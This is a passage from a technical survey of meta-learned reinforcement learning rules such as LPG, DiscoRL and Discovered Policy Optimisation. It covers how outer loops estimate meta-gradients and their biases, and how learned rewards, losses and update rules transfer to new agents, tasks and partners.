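The memory seems to hold something like an estimate of how large rewards are, which the rule uses to scale its updates. Designers of ordinary algorithms often add a normalisation step for the same purpose. On a larger version of Catch, freezing the memory after 400 updates barely reduced the final score (0.95 instead of 0.97), while resetting it throughout gave 0.79, so most of the information the rule needs from its memory seems to be available early. In a simplified version of Breakout, agents coped with all five reward scales Luo tried,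 relative to their own scores with unscaled rewards, whether or not the memory was reset. The rule may therefore need its memory to handle small rewards in some games but not others.

### The objective reward is still an input

LPG and DiscoRL do not change the goal. The rule receives the objective reward as an input at every step and learns how to use it, and the outer loop scores the resulting agents by that same reward. Unlike an agent trained with one of EPG's reward-free losses, an agent trained with a discovered rule should respond when the designer changes the reward. In one of Luo's tests, the reward changed sign partway through training, and agents using Disco103 ended close to a perfect score, as did A2C agents.

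A designer can therefore reuse the rule for a new task by supplying a new reward, as with any standard algorithm. However, the method does not guarantee that the rule will increase whatever reward it receives. It did so in the environments used for discovery, but it may have acquired biases that suit only those environments. Oh and colleagues raised this concern about LPG in 2020. They argued that it would be hard for such biases to enter a rule whose only information about its environment is rewards, but that more work was needed to rule them out. In a mild case from the experiments on Catch, the rule without its memory no longer trained good agents when every reward was multiplied by 0.001, although this scaling leaves the designer's preferences unchanged.

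### Discovered Policy Optimisation

Lu and colleagues wrote the Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO) formula after plotting LPO's learned penalty $f_\eta(\rho, A)$, where $\rho$ is an action's new probability divided by its old one and $A$ is the action's advantage.

The plots showed how strongly LPO pushes an action's probability up or down for each combination of $\rho$ and $A$. Two features appeared consistently. When an action looks bad, LPO lowers its probability to a certain point and then pushes it back up if it falls further. When an action looks good, the upward push fades gradually, and it fades sooner for very large advantages, which may be errors by the critic. DPO reproduces both:

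$$f(\rho, A) = \begin{cases} \max\!\big(0,\; (\rho - 1)A - 2\tanh\frac{(\rho-1)A}{2}\big) & A \ge 0 \\[4pt] \max\!\big(0,\; A\log\rho - 0.6\tanh\frac{A\log\rho}{0.6}\big) & A < 0 \end{cases}$$

The agent maximises $\rho A - f(\rho, A)$, so one can calculate the formula's effect without training anything. If the new policy chooses an action 1.5 times as often as the old one, the formula applies 94% of the full upward push when the action's advantage is 1, and 42% when it is 4. Lu and colleagues call this cautious optimism. PPO stops pushing completely when this ratio reaches a fixed limit such as 1.2, so the formula pushes harder than PPO beyond that limit.

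For an action with an advantage of −1, the update lowers the probability until it reaches about 56% of its old value, and raises it if it falls below that point. With an advantage of −2, the turning point is about 70%. The worse an action's estimated advantage, the less of its probability it loses in one round of updates. This protects actions that a noisy estimate has made look much worse than they are. The probability can still fall further over many rounds, because each round starts from the current policy.

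Both features keep the policy from settling too early. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, policies trained with LPO or DPO had clearly higher entropy throughout training than those trained with PPO. Designers often add an entropy bonus to get this effect, but here the penalty alone produced it. Across a set of simulated robots, DPO performed as well as LPO, the network it was based on. Both beat PPO in most cases, even though LPO had been trained only on Ant and every setting had been chosen for PPO.

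Lu and colleagues also had to decide which features of LPO mattered when they wrote the formula. LPO's plots repeatedly showed sharp spikes near $\rho = 1$, but adding them to the formula didn't improve it, and the team concluded that they were probably artefacts of the network.

Much of the formula comes from PPO, since LPO began as PPO's penalty plus a small learned correction. When Lu and colleagues started from a random penalty instead, the outer loop learned a cutoff like PPO's, but only for negative advantages, and the result performed much worse than LPO. That run used 350 TPU workers for two days, while LPO used four GPUs for the same time. They also warn that LPO may have adapted to details of the PPO code it was built on, in which case a formula copied from it would have the same problem.

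### What is lost when a rule stays a neural network

DPO keeps LPO's guarantee that exact maximisation never lowers the return, and anyone can check by hand that its formula meets the conditions for that guarantee. LPO's network meets them by construction. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) explains that every input contains a factor of $1-\rho$ or $\log\rho$ and that the network has no bias terms, so its output is zero when those factors are zero. A network can therefore have such a guarantee if its designers restrict it enough. LPG and DiscoRL are far less restricted and have no comparable guarantee.

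With a discovered rule, a question that a formula would answer in a minute can also become a research project. To find out how Disco103's memory affects its response to the size of rewards, Luo ran 1,008 training runs on three versions of Catch. Effects that seem to come from the rule can also have other causes. In one experiment, Luo swapped the agent's left and right actions partway through training, and agents using Disco103 recovered much faster than DQN. But DQN stored up to 100,000 steps, so it was still training on steps recorded before the swap. When Luo cut its storage to the 28,672 steps that the Disco103 agents had, DQN did slightly better than they did. Controls are also needed when agents learn alongside other learners. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* ran 70 control conditions before attributing Disco103's unusual behaviour in that setting to the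 rule.

The usual tools are poorly suited to converting these networks into formulas afterwards. Goldie and colleagues ruled out automatic conversion for LPG because, by their count, it takes 19 inputs per step. A formula covering 20 steps would therefore have 380 variables, and the search space grows exponentially with the length of the formula. They also couldn't ask a language model to propose a replacement, because the model needs an existing algorithm to start from and no known algorithm uses a prediction vector like LPG's. Even where conversion worked, the formulas tended to contain so many constants that they were only moderately readable.

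The same comparison gives the best argument for keeping the network. Of the approaches that Goldie and colleagues tested, only learned networks could make good use of many inputs over long stretches of training. DPO was readable because it changes only one penalty with two inputs, but such a narrow search could never have discovered a new kind of prediction. DiscoRL could, but nobody can write down the rule it found. People can still use that rule because Oh and colleagues released Disco103's weights under an open-source licence, which also made the later audits possible.

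Searching over programs could in principle invent new predictions and still produce readable code, since a candidate program in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* can define additional networks and train them alongside the policy. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) instead uses language models to rewrite three established algorithms, and reports improvements over its own baselines on all 26 tasks it audited. For SAC, a popular algorithm for controlling robots, the median gain over 17 tasks was 39.8%. Some of the individual gains are unreliable. On a task where a robot arm pushes an object, the average return rose from 5 to 1,825, but with a standard deviation of 1,875, so the new program may work well in some runs and fail in others.

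## How the outer loop estimates its gradient and where the estimate goes wrong

LPG's outer loop traced the effect of $\eta$ through only five policy updates at a time, although its longest lifetimes contained about 23,400. Nearly every gradient-based outer loop takes a similar shortcut, and the shortcut affects which training signals the loop selects. Evolution and program search don't need the derivative, but they have to save computation in other ways.

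### What an exact gradient would cost

If each update has the form $\theta_{i+1} = \theta_i + f_\eta(\theta_i, \mathcal{D}_i)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\theta_{i+1}}{d\eta} = \Big(I + \frac{\partial f_\eta}{\partial \theta_i}\Big)\frac{d\theta_i}{d\eta} + \frac{\partial f_\eta}{\partial \eta}$$

The last term is the direct effect of $\eta$ on this update, and the first carries forward its effect on all earlier ones. There are two ways to compute this. Forward mode updates the matrix $d\theta_i/d\eta$ as the agent trains. This takes little compute and memory if $\eta$ is a single step size, but if the agent and the learned reward have a million weights each, the matrix has a trillion entries. Reverse mode works backwards from the final return and never builds the matrix, but it needs the intermediate results of every update.

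A standard way to save memory is to store only the weights and the optimiser's state after each update, then recompute the rest when needed. An agent with a million weights and the Adam optimiser, which keeps two running averages per weight, still needs about 12 megabytes per update. That comes to 280 gigabytes for one of LPG's longest lifetimes, and LPG ran 960 lifetimes in parallel. Storing fewer checkpoints saves more memory but makes each gradient slower to compute, and the outer loop needs thousands of them.

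A long chain of updates can also make the gradient useless. If each update increases small differences in the weights by 1%, 1,000 updates multiply them by about 21,000, while if each update shrinks them by 1%, almost nothing is left.

Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, reduced memory use without approximation. Differentiating through a gradient step requires products of a second-derivative matrix with a vector. Standard software computes these with reverse mode inside reverse mode, which stores the intermediate results of the inner backward pass. Because the matrix is symmetric, the outer pass can use forward mode, which avoids storing those results. In tests with language models of 57 to 306 million parameters, working memory fell by about 75% or more in four fifths of the configurations, and the median reduction in running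 time was 12%. The method still stores checkpoints for each update, and the tests used windows of only two to eight updates, so it helps more with large agents than with long lifetimes.

### Short windows favour quick starters

The outer loop usually estimates its gradient by truncated backpropagation, which differentiates through a short window of updates and ignores everything outside it. The length of the window can change which reward signal the outer loop selects. Suppose agents trained on signal A earn an objective reward of 1 per episode from the start, while agents trained on signal B earn nothing for the first 20 episodes, because they are still exploring, and 2 per episode after that. Over $N \ge 20$ episodes, A earns $N$ and B earns $2(N-20)$, so the two tie at $N = 40$. An outer loop that scores 30 episodes selects A by 30 to 20, while one that scores 100 selects B by 160 to 100.

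Discounting has a similar effect even without truncation. If lifetimes are endless and the outer objective discounts reward by $\gamma$ per episode, B scores higher than A only if $2\gamma^{20} > 1$, which requires $\gamma$ above about 0.966. With ten-step episodes, a discount of 0.99 per step is about 0.904 per episode, which makes B worth about a quarter as much as A. A lifetime value function can add predicted reward from beyond the window, but it doesn't remove the discount.

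Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* how large this bias can be when an outer loop tunes step sizes. Their simplest case was a bowl-shaped loss in 1,000 dimensions, steep in some directions and shallow in others, with noisy gradients. A large step size makes the weights jitter in the steep directions, so reducing it lowers the loss immediately, but progress in the shallow directions needs large steps for a long time. After 250 steps, the expected loss was 63.9 with a schedule that minimised the loss one step ahead, 42.2 with the best fixed settings, and 4.25 with a schedule tuned for all 250 steps.

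The same thing happened with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. With a schedule tuned over 100 steps, the training loss at step 20,000 was more than a thousand times as high as with a schedule tuned over all 20,000, although the difference in classification errors was less drastic. Wu and colleagues gave the outer loop far more computation than would be practical, so poor optimisation can't explain the result, and a better optimiser would only follow the short-horizon objective more closely.

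In their analysis, the bias arises only when there is both noise and uneven curvature; otherwise, looking one step ahead is optimal. The tasks they studied were supervised, but reinforcement learning usually has plenty of both, so the bias probably occurs there too.

### Longer windows bring more noise

Lengthening the window is the obvious remedy. *One Step at a Time* (Bonnet, Caron and colleagues, 2021) tested it on the game Snake, where the best possible return was 143. An outer loop tuned four settings of an A2C agent, including its discount. Each meta-gradient was computed over several updates, of which only the first was kept.

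| Updates looked ahead | Final return | Noise in the meta-gradient, relative to one update |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed settings) | 67 | – |
| 1 | 85 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 114 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 97 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 86 | 23.5 |
| 1 to 3, mixed | 115 | 1.7 |
| 1 to 5, mixed | 113 | 2.6 |

Performance peaked at three updates, while the noise kept growing. In a simpler prediction problem, where the team could average 256 meta-gradients at every step, longer windows did better, which suggests that noise was the problem in Snake. The mixed versions take a weighted average of the meta-gradients for different windows, with more weight on the shorter ones (about 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21 with three updates). Each result averages only three runs, and the returns with one update varied a lot between runs, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Looking ahead also takes extra experience that the agent never trains on.

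Another error comes from the data. When $\eta$ changes an early policy, it also changes the experience that later policies learn from. Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, write the full gradient over $K$ updates as

$$\nabla_\eta J_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \mathbb{E}\Big[ R(\tau_k)\Big( \underbrace{\nabla_\eta\theta_k\, \nabla_{\theta_k} \log p(\tau_k;\theta_k)}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j<k} \nabla_\eta\theta_j\, \nabla_{\theta_j} \log p(\mathcal{D}_j;\theta_j)}_{\text{sampling correction}} \Big)\Big]$$

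where $R(\tau_k)$ is the return of an episode $\tau_k$ played by the policy after $k$ updates, and $\mathcal{D}_j$ is the batch of experience used for update $j+1$. Most meta-gradient algorithms leave out the correction, including LIRPG and LPG. For LIRPG this does no harm within its own one-update window, since the policy that collected the data counts as a constant. Over several updates it can matter a great deal for exploration. Suppose a larger bonus would have made the first policy more likely to find food, and later policies would have learned from that discovery. Without the correction, the meta-gradient treats the recorded data as fixed and gives the bonus no credit for making the discovery more likely.

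Vuorio and colleagues compared the uncorrected and corrected gradients on bandits, using an outer loop that tuned one step size for early learning and another for late learning. When the step sizes started near their best values, the uncorrected gradient moved them away, while the corrected one converged. But the full corrected gradient had several orders of magnitude more variance than the estimate that took the least computation. The variance of the correction also grows with the size of the inner batches, because every trajectory in a batch affects the next policy.

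Vuorio and colleagues then tried a grid world in which two objects swapped rewards every 6,400 steps, and the outer loop trained a small network to set the agent's entropy bonus. Window length mattered most. The correction seemed to help with short windows but made learning very slow with long ones. They concluded that none of the estimators they tried was good enough to train complex forms of $\eta$. That conclusion was too pessimistic, because DiscoRL has since trained a large rule with truncated meta-gradients, although the training took a huge amount of computation.

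Researchers also disagree somewhat about second derivatives. Several earlier methods insert an estimate of the second derivative of the *expected* return into the meta-gradient. Vuorio and colleagues point out that a real agent's update comes from a particular batch, so the correct derivative is that of the update it actually made. Ordinary backpropagation computes this derivative, and using the expected version instead adds bias.

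*A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* instead analyses expected updates, and its upper bound on the bias contains a factor greater than 1 raised to the power $K-1$. If the factor were 1.1, this term would be about 1.5 for five updates and 107 for fifty. The bound applies to the difference between an estimate and the true gradient for the same window. Truncation bias, which longer windows usually reduce, is the gap between the gradient for the window and the gradient for the whole lifetime. Lengthening the window can therefore increase the first error while reducing the second.

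### Implicit differentiation at the inner optimum

Implicit differentiation avoids the chain of updates by assuming that the inner loop has converged. At a minimum $\theta^*$ of the agent's loss, $\nabla_\theta L_\eta(\theta^*) = 0$. This must remain true when $\eta$ changes slightly, so differentiating both sides with respect to $\eta$ gives

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\eta} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 L_\eta}{\partial\theta^2}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 L_\eta}{\partial\theta\,\partial\eta}, \qquad \nabla_\eta J(\theta^*) = \left(\frac{d\theta^*}{d\eta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta J(\theta^*)$$

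This calculation does not depend on how many updates the agent made. In practice, the matrix is far too large to invert, so one solves a linear system approximately instead.

In a two-armed bandit with a reward of $\eta > 0$ for arm 1 and nothing for arm 2, the best policy has $\theta = \infty$, so the formula can't be applied because there is no finite minimum to differentiate at. An entropy bonus with weight $c$, which rewards the agent for keeping both arms possible, creates a finite minimum at $\theta^* = \eta/c$. The formula then gives $d\theta^*/d\eta = 1/c$ and $\nabla_\eta J = p(1-p)/c$. With $\eta = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, the agent picks arm 1 with probability 0.88, and the meta-gradient is 0.21.

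Implicit differentiation has the opposite bias from truncation because it counts only the end point. It favours B over A whatever the lifetime, even one of 25 episodes, in which A earns 25 and B earns 10. This is a problem for reward design, where a learned reward is often meant to help an agent that has no time to converge. BARFI, which uses this kind of gradient, partly compensates by penalising high discounts. The formula is also only approximate if the inner loop stops before it converges.

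### Bootstrapped targets

Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, found a way to use information from later updates without differentiating through them.

1. The agent makes $K$ updates with the current $\eta$, which gives $\theta_K$.
2. It continues from there for a few more updates with the same $\eta$, then takes one ordinary gradient step on a hand-written objective. The resulting policy $\tilde\pi$ is the target.
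3. The outer loop treats the target as fixed and moves $\eta$ so that the first $K$ updates end closer to it:

$$\eta \leftarrow \eta - \beta\, \nabla_\eta D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tilde\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\theta_K(\eta)}\big)$$

The agent thus learns to reach in $K$ updates a policy that currently takes it more than $K$. A baseline actor-critic agent that tuned its own loss settings with one-step meta-gradients had a median score of about 350% of human performance on 57 Atari games. Replacing its outer objective with one that matches a target one step ahead raised the median to about 500%. Matching value estimates as well as policies gave about 520%, and a target four steps ahead gave about 610%.

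Flennerhag and colleagues attribute about 45% of that gain to using a better optimiser for the target's final step, 30% to the longer horizon, and 25% to the way they measured distance. Differentiating through one update with a target three steps further on was also 200% faster than differentiating through four updates.

The ordinary gradient step at the end of the target is essential. When the team built the whole target with the learned settings, training could break down. A rule that never changed the policy would perfectly match a target built only from its own updates, so something outside the rule has to define progress. Even with that step, the target mostly shows where the current signal leads. It could help an agent trained on B get through its 20 unrewarded episodes faster, but it does little to move an outer loop that has settled on A toward B.

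### Outer loops that treat training as a black box

Evolution strategies, as in EPG, need only a score for each lifetime, so they can evaluate A and B over all 100 episodes, and their memory use doesn't grow with the number of updates. But each change to $\eta$ requires many complete lifetimes, and the number of samples needed grows with the number of parameters. In the bandit tests, Vuorio and colleagues found a point at which evolution's variance fell below that of the fully corrected meta-gradient, and they expect the advantage to grow with longer lifetimes. In the grid world, evolution learned quickly but then drifted away from a good solution.

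Another option is to treat the outer loop as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* treats the reward function as an agent whose action at each step is the reward it outputs. A recurrent network produces a normal distribution from which each reward is sampled, and PPO trains the network to increase the objective return over the lifetime. The policy's updates count as part of the environment, so the outer loop doesn't have to differentiate through them, and the inner algorithm can be arbitrarily complex. In this paper the inner algorithm was also PPO, with 64 passes over each batch, and differentiating through that many updates would take a lot of computation.

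Unlike evolution, this method can assign credit to individual rewards within a lifetime. Its estimates are likely to be noisier than a meta-gradient's, because it has to discover by trial how a reward affects the policy instead of calculating this from the update. On three simulated robot tasks, new agents that trained for 4,000 steps succeeded more often with the learned reward than with hand-designed detailed rewards. With a sparse reward alone, they made little or no progress. The experiments didn't include meta-gradients or evolution, so they don't show which outer loop makes better use of its computation. Each lifetime also had only eight training episodes, too few for the benefits of a signal like B to appear.

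| Method | Main cost | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full backpropagation with sampling correction | Memory and time for every update of a lifetime | None | Very high |
| Truncated backpropagation | Grows with the window | Favours early gains | Low for one update, then rises fast |
| Implicit differentiation | Training to convergence, then solving a linear system | Ignores how fast the agent learns | Depends on how well samples pin down the curvature |
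| Bootstrapped targets | A few extra updates | Depends on the target | Successive gradients agreed far more than with the baseline on Atari |
| Evolution strategies | Many lifetimes per change to $\eta$ | Small, from averaging over nearby $\eta$ | High, but grows slowly with lifetime |
| Black-box reinforcement learning | Many lifetimes | Small, apart from the outer discount | Probably higher than for meta-gradients |

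### Networks, copies of networks, or code

The outer loop can also search over formulas or programs, which have no gradient with respect to their structure. Goldie and colleagues compared five ways of producing a learned algorithm. Besides training a network directly and asking a language model for code, they tried distillation, which trains a second model to reproduce the first one's outputs on synthetic inputs. The second model was a network of the same size, a smaller network or a formula. These are their overall ratings:

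| Approach | Experience needed | Search time | Readability | Handles complex algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained by evolution or meta-gradient | High | Slow | Bad | Best |
| Copy in a network of the same size | No extra | Slow | Bad | Good |
| Copy in a smaller network | No extra | Medium | Bad | Good |
| Copy as a formula | No extra | Medium to slow | Medium | Bad |
| Code from a language model | Low | Fast | Good | Medium |

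Copying a network into another of the same size sometimes improved results on new tasks, perhaps because the copy loses some quirks of the original. Copying failed for a recurrent optimiser that runs through the whole of training, because the team could only make copies from sequences of up to 100 steps. The language model did best on a simple optimiser whose inputs were the weights, gradients and running averages of gradients, but there its code had the advantage of a step size that the team had tuned separately for each environment.

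Language models have improved since then, and two 2026 searches gave them more freedom. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* banned critics and bootstrapped value estimates during the search, in the hope of finding something new. The two best programs instead learn a model of the environment and train the policy on short plans made with it, but the paper describes them as new combinations of known mechanisms. Final scores depended heavily on the language model, ranging from 0.65 to 0.69 out of 1 with GPT-5.2 and from 0.37 to 0.47 with Claude 4.5 Opus, though there were only two searches per model. Each search took about 1,200 GPU-hours.

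*RLDISCOVER* saves computation by screening programs in stages. Each program first trains for 50,000 steps with one random seed. The most promising programs then train for 200,000 steps with two seeds, and five finalists train for a million steps with three. For 230 candidates, this takes about 87 GPU-hours instead of an estimated 1,330. But the first screen covers only 5% of a full run, which reintroduces the bias of a short window. The best program of each round normally advances, but others advance only if they beat the current leader's score at the same early stage, so a program that learns like signal B would usually be eliminated before it earned any reward.

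Noise also makes the selection harder. On one robot task, a single program scored 2.9, 2,887 and 3.9 with three different seeds, so a one-seed screen would depend almost entirely on luck. The size of the improvement also depends on the starting code. On nine locomotion tasks, the median improvement was 20% when the search began from the team's own implementation of SAC, but only 2.6% when it began from stronger open-source versions. Much of the 20% may therefore have come from repairing a weak baseline.

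## How well learned rewards, losses and rules transfer

Finding a training signal usually takes far more computation than training one agent with it, so much of its value depends on reuse. A reused signal can face four kinds of change:

- A new agent has a different network, set of actions or learning algorithm.
- A new task has a goal or an environment that the outer loop never used.
- Longer training takes the agent beyond the lifetimes that the outer loop scored.
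- Other learners share the environment and change it as they learn.

Some experiments combine two of these changes, which makes their results harder to interpret.

### New agents

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* learned a reward for Random ABC by training actor-critic agents that could move in four directions. It then used that reward to train agents whose left and right moves and up and down moves were swapped, agents with four extra diagonal moves, and Q-learners. The reward helped in all three cases. MAML and RL², which transfer policies, did badly with the swapped moves and could not handle the other two changes.

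This test covers only one small room, and it somewhat favours the learned reward over RL². Each action had the same effect throughout meta-training, so RL² was not trained to check what the actions do. If the outer loop had shuffled the actions between lifetimes, a policy with memory might have learned to try each one first and then adapt.

A learned loss depends more on the agent's network. *Evolved Policy Gradients* (EPG) evolved a loss on simulated walkers whose policies had two layers of 64 tanh units, then used it to train policies with other numbers of layers and units and another activation function. The new agents learned to walk, but not as well as agents with the original network. One likely reason is that the loss also regulates the size of policy updates, and the same gradient step can change the behaviour of two networks by different amounts.

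Update rules have transferred across larger differences between training and test settings. Most of the environments that Oh and colleagues used to discover LPG were so small that the agents stored their policies in tables, yet the rule could later train neural networks on Atari. People still had to choose the step size for each new kind of agent, and much of the adjustment may have come from that choice. Oh and colleagues also report that DiscoRL works for agents with many more parameters than the agents used to discover it.

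### New tasks

Evolved Policy Gradients also tested its loss on simulated four-legged robots, called ants, that had to reach a target. During meta-training, every target was to the right. With new targets on the right, RL² solved the task almost at once, and ants trained from scratch with the evolved loss matched it after 8,192 steps. When the targets were on the left instead, the RL² ants kept walking right, but more slowly. MAML's ants also started in the wrong direction and made some progress after ten updates, which took about 82,000 steps of experience. Ants trained with the evolved loss quickly learned to walk left.

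The loss had an advantage here because a new ant does not have to unlearn walking right, and because, according to the paper, the loss receives the target's location as an input. The new task was also fairly similar to the training task. The ants' starting rotation varied during meta-training, so the loss had probably already trained ants with targets in many directions relative to their bodies.

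Moving LPG from grid worlds to Atari was a much larger change, but its agents did worse than A2C overall. DiscoRL has the strongest evidence of transfer to new tasks. Oh and colleagues discovered Disco57 on Atari alone and tested it on ProcGen and DMLab, then added those games to the training set for Disco103. They tested both rules on three games outside both training sets: Crafter, a survival game; NetHack, a text-based dungeon game; and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Both rules performed well, even though the observations and actions in these games are very different from those in the training games.

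Luo tested Disco103 on much smaller tasks, where the results were less consistent. In a version of Catch that never resets, Disco103 scored 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect play, compared with 0.77 for DQN. DQN did better in a tracking task that also runs without resets, scoring 0.96 to Disco103's 0.73. A2C scored 0.01 on the endless version of Catch, but this is weak evidence for Disco103 because this A2C setup can't learn without an end-of-episode signal. Hiding that signal in ordinary Catch cut A2C's score from 0.996 to 0.001.

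Disco103 also showed no special ability to explore. In DeepSea, an agent finds the main reward only by making a long series of correct moves. With 12 moves, Disco103 solved the task in 12 of 15 runs, while A2C and DQN each solved it in 11. In a second test, also with 12 moves, A2C found the reward in all 15 runs and Disco103 in 11.

### A rule trained on random games

People designed all the games used to discover DiscoRL, and there are only so many of them. *GREMLIN* replaces them with games made from random neural networks. Each game has a state of 32 numbers, four actions and episodes of exactly 128 steps. One random network determines how the state changes after each action. Two others, $b$ and $f$, determine the reward:

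$$r_t = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\big[a_t \ne b(s_t)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, f(s_{t+1})$$

The agent loses half a point whenever it doesn't take the action that $b$ selects for the current state. It also gains or loses up to half a point depending on the score, from −1 to 1, that $f$ gives the next state. An agent can therefore do better than always following $b$ if a small loss now leads to states with higher scores.

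Many such games would be of little use for learning a rule, so each candidate was screened by training a variant of DQN on it twice, for 65,536 steps each time. A game was kept only if both agents beat the best constant action and the best repeating sequence of actions. Sixteen of the games that passed became the training set. Discovery took about 616 GPU-hours.

New agents trained with the resulting rule closed 88% to 98% of the gap between random play and DQN on the training games, depending on the group. They closed 96% of the gap on four random games that the outer loop had not used. The rule therefore transfers well within this family, though the screening may make DQN look stronger than it would on unscreened games.

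The same paper then compared this rule with Disco103 and DQN on six human-designed games. Every agent was a small network with two layers of 64 units, trained for 4 million steps. The table shows the average score and standard deviation across five agents.

| Game | Rule from random games | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −227 ± 153 | −97 ± 3 | −82 ± 3 |
| Lunar Lander | 47 ± 23 | 94 ± 25 | 188 ± 74 |
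| Breakout | 3.5 ± 2.8 | 1.6 ± 0.5 | 9.2 ± 1.1 |
| Space Invaders | 178 ± 139 | 220 ± 57 | 297 ± 46 |
| Q*Bert | 282 ± 133 | 874 ± 467 | 409 ± 116 |
| Seaquest | 189 ± 26 | 441 ± 94 | 389 ± 185 |

The rule learned from random games beat its untrained version on all six games, so some of its training carried over to very different games. It scored below DQN on all six and below Disco103 on all but Breakout. It was also unreliable. In Space Invaders, three agents scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN's average, while the other two scored 19 and 34, far below the untrained rule's average of 150. On Acrobot, its agents almost never reached the goal within 500,000 steps, but four of the five had learned to do so by 4 million.

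One possible explanation is that the random games give a reward at every step, whereas an Acrobot agent has to build up momentum before it sees any benefit. The rule may also have needed more training. The paper reports only one discovery run, which isn't enough to separate these explanations or show how often discovery would succeed.

Disco103 beat DQN on Seaquest and Q*Bert and trailed it on the other four tasks. Its lead on Seaquest was smaller than the variation between agents. Its lead on Q*Bert does not depend on the one agent that scored 1,657, because the other four averaged about 678, more than DQN's best agent scored. The four Atari games were in Disco103's training set, so they test only whether it transfers to a new kind of agent. Acrobot and Lunar Lander also test whether it transfers to new tasks. It trailed DQN on both, but only slightly on Acrobot, where the untrained rule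 scored −499.

DQN had a small advantage in the tests because its agents always took the action with the highest estimated value during evaluation, while the others sampled actions from their policies. The learned rules also used a single step size for all six games, and a badly chosen step size can make a good rule perform poorly.

### Longer training

Evolved Policy Gradients (EPG) provides the clearest test of longer training. It evolved a loss for simulated hoppers over lifetimes of 128 policy updates, then used that loss to train new agents for 1,536 updates. The agents' returns began to fall after the first 128 updates and eventually collapsed. The outer objective had measured only the return after the last of the 128 updates, so it did not favor losses that preserve a good policy during further training. The loss had also rarely been applied to policies that were already competent.

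The team fixed this by starting outer-loop lifetimes from policies that earlier lifetimes had produced. Agents trained with the new loss kept learning past the original horizon. MetaGenRL had the opposite problem. Its loss became worse at training new agents after its own agents had become competent. Both failures suggest that a learned loss is reliable only for policies similar to those used in meta-training, so an outer loop should probably include both untrained and experienced agents.

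There is less evidence about long training with discovered rules. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL still works when agents train on much more data than they did during discovery. Luo trained Disco103 agents on a larger version of Catch for about 1.16 million steps and saw no collapse, but these runs were far shorter than the agent lifetimes used for discovery. Step size mattered more in that experiment. Agents with a step size of 0.01 reached their own final level after about 133,000 steps and scored 0.974, while those with a step size of 0.0003 needed about 500,000 steps but scored 0.995.

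### Other learners

When two agents learn together, a better team score doesn't show which of them has improved. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* separates their contributions by swapping trained agents with their untrained versions. Let $J(F,P)$ be the team's return when the agent under study, $F$, works with partner $P$, and let the subscripts 0 and $T$ mark their policies before and after training. Then

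$$J(F_T,P_T) - J(F_0,P_0) = \underbrace{J(F_T,P_0) - J(F_0,P_0)}_{\text{agent's own gain}} + \underbrace{J(F_0,P_T) - J(F_0,P_0)}_{\text{partner's own gain}} + \text{joint effect}$$

where the joint effect is whatever the two separate gains leave unexplained, such as habits that work only between these two partners.

This was applied to a navigation task in which simulated robots must all reach their goals. After 131,080 steps of training with Disco103, the team's return had risen by 1.07, but the agent's own gain was −0.12. The partner and the joint effect contributed the other 1.19. An untrained partner is a harsh test, because the agent may have learned to rely on sensible behaviour from others. But with ten unfamiliar partners, most of them trained, the agent's return still changed by only −0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

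Part of the problem was that training was too short. After 1.05 million steps, return with unfamiliar partners had risen by 1.38 with Disco103 and by 1.25 with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. But MAPPO's agents finished the task much more often. With unfamiliar partners, all the robots were at their goals at the same time in 95% of episodes with MAPPO and 46% with Disco103. Robots earn reward for getting closer to their goals, so a team can have a high return even if one robot stops short.

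The most striking result comes from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn points by delivering soup. The agents trained for 262,160 steps and then played with ten unfamiliar partners: four trained by reinforcement learning, four that imitate recorded play and two that follow a hand-written script. The figures for the other eight partners can be calculated from the published averages.

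| | Disco103 | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the partner from training | 2.81 | 18.49 |
| Average score with ten unfamiliar partners | 9.96 | 2.99 |
| Change from the same agents before training | −3.38 | −9.81 |
| Average with the two scripted partners | 47.24 | 11.48 |
| Average with the other eight | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Share of time that the cooks block each other | 12.8% | 28.1% |

When MAPPO's agents play with other partners, their score drops from 18.49 to 2.99, which supports the paper's conclusion that they learn rigid routines. The evidence for its other conclusion, that Disco103's agents remain flexible, is weaker. Almost all of Disco103's advantage comes from the two scripted partners, who can make and deliver soup without help. With the other eight, MAPPO did slightly better, although both scores are close to zero.

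Both methods also made agents worse partners than they were before training, when an agent paired with a scripted cook scored about 64. Disco103's agents may have kept more of that score because they had learned less and so interfered less. With their training partners, they delivered at least one soup in only 9% of episodes, compared with 47% for MAPPO. The experiment therefore shows that Disco103's agents are less disruptive to a competent stranger, but not that they are better at cooperating.

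Disco103 also depends more than MAPPO on how its partner learns. In another task, two agents keep formation in the wind, and the one in front shelters the other. Disco103's average return during training was 0.31 when its partner learned from the shared experience and −0.44 when its partner learned in a separate copy of the world. MAPPO's average returns were about 0.46 and 0.45.

The paper attributes this to the physical link between the agents, and Disco103's gap grew from 0.47 with no sheltering to 0.79 as the sheltering effect became stronger. But something else accounts for the initial 0.47, which is more than half of the final gap. Disco103 was discovered with agents that each had their own environment, and it has no input that describes how a partner will respond to its updates.

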